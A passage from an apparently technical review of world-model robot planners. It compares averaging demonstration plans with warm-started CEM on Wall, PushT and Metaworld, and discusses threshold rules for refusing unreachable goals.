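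Averaging the retrieved plans can work better than using a model to choose one of them. Suppose the cost is the squared distance from a perfect plan, and each retrieved plan differs from the perfect one by a shared offset of 0.1 plus random scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single plan then has an average cost of 0.1² + 0.5² = 0.26. If the model's predictions don't separate good plans from bad ones, choosing with the model does no better than picking a plan at random, so the average cost stays at 0.26. Averaging 30 plans divides the squared scatter by 30, which lowers the cost to about 0.02.

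This reasoning fails if the plans solve the task in different ways or at different times. On Wall, averaging solved only 3 of 64 problems because the recorded agents passed the door at different moments, and the average path missed it. A warm start solved 59, while ordinary CEM solved 39. On PushT, averaging solved 44 of 96 problems, while a warm start solved 80 with DINO-WM and 79 with JEPA-WM. The model ranks plans well on these two tasks, so continuing to use it helps.

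Averaging also uses the robot's position at the goal to search the demonstrations, and a goal image doesn't directly supply that position. Without it, averaging solved only 13 of the 168 Metaworld tasks. Much of averaging's advantage over a warm start came from placing the hand correctly after both methods had already placed the object. A policy trained to imitate the demonstrations did as well as averaging on Metaworld, so averaging's result there supports imitation as much as it supports a better planner.

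Averaging doesn't use the world model, so it can't exploit the model's errors when a goal is unreachable. But the search always returns the 30 nearest sequences, however poor the match. If the door is shut and the demonstrations show agents walking through it when it was open, those demonstrations match the start and the goal perfectly, and the robot walks into the door. Its movements would resemble recorded ones, which may be gentler than the actions CEM finds. If no demonstration comes near the goal position, the poor match could serve as a warning, though Jia and colleagues didn't test that.

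Adding demonstrations may have no effect when goals are beyond the planning horizon. Expand did not change the results under the official Metaworld protocol, where goals are too far away to reach with a single plan.

### Refusing a goal

All these methods can change which plan the planner returns, but the planner still returns a plan. Refusing the goal is a separate decision, which none of the planner studies above tests.

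*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) gave unsolvable tasks to planners built on language models, which can at least answer that no plan exists. They recognized that the task was unsolvable in 32 of 360 episodes (8.9%), and they wrongly refused a solvable task in one of 1,440 episodes. Of the 22 correct refusals by planners that had to write the whole plan in advance, 13 came from a single task in which no gripper could pick up a ball. For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) lists eight kinds of request that a model should decline, including physically impossible ones and ones that need an ability the robot lacks. We can't predict from these results how a latent-distance planner would do, but they show that a planner able to refuse an impossible task may not do so.

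The simplest rule for a latent-distance planner is to refuse when the chosen plan's predicted cost exceeds a threshold, but an adversarial plan would pass because its predicted cost is low. A second threshold on the round-trip residual would catch some of these plans. In the example with the unreachable goal, the planner would refuse because the falsely predicted plan would fail the residual test and the accurately predicted plan would fail the cost test. However, a plan through the wall with a residual of zero would pass both tests. Tian and colleagues show that the residual improves the ranking of candidates within a search, but a fixed threshold must separate working plans from failing ones across problems, and they don't report how well the residual does that.

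Another rule would compare the plan with standing still. If nothing else in the scene moves, the true cost of standing still is the latent distance from the current image to the goal, c₀, which needs no prediction. Suppose the model underestimates a plan's cost by at most G. Then the plan really ends closer to the goal than the robot is now whenever

ĉ(â) + G < c₀.

G is hard to choose. In the earlier Wall example, the plan straight at the wall had a predicted cost of 0.1 and a true cost of 5, so G would have to be at least 4.9. If c₀ is 4, the rule rejects that plan (0.1 + 4.9 = 5.0), but it also rejects the working plan through the door (0.3 + 4.9 = 5.2). Any G small enough to accept the door plan would also accept the wall plan. The rule also rejects the first part of a necessary detour if that part ends farther from the goal in latent space than it began.

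A planner that refused every goal would never execute a false plan, so a rule for when to refuse has to balance false refusals against false plans. A test of the rule would need both reachable and unreachable goals to measure the two kinds of error.

The robot also needs something to do after it refuses. Standing still is reasonable for an arm on a table, and on the short RoboCasa tasks it did nearly as well as planning with DINO-WM. It doesn't suit a unicycle robot such as the Mini Wheelbot, which needs its motors to stay upright, or an arm that has already started to throw. These robots need a safe, controlled movement that someone has designed before the planner runs.
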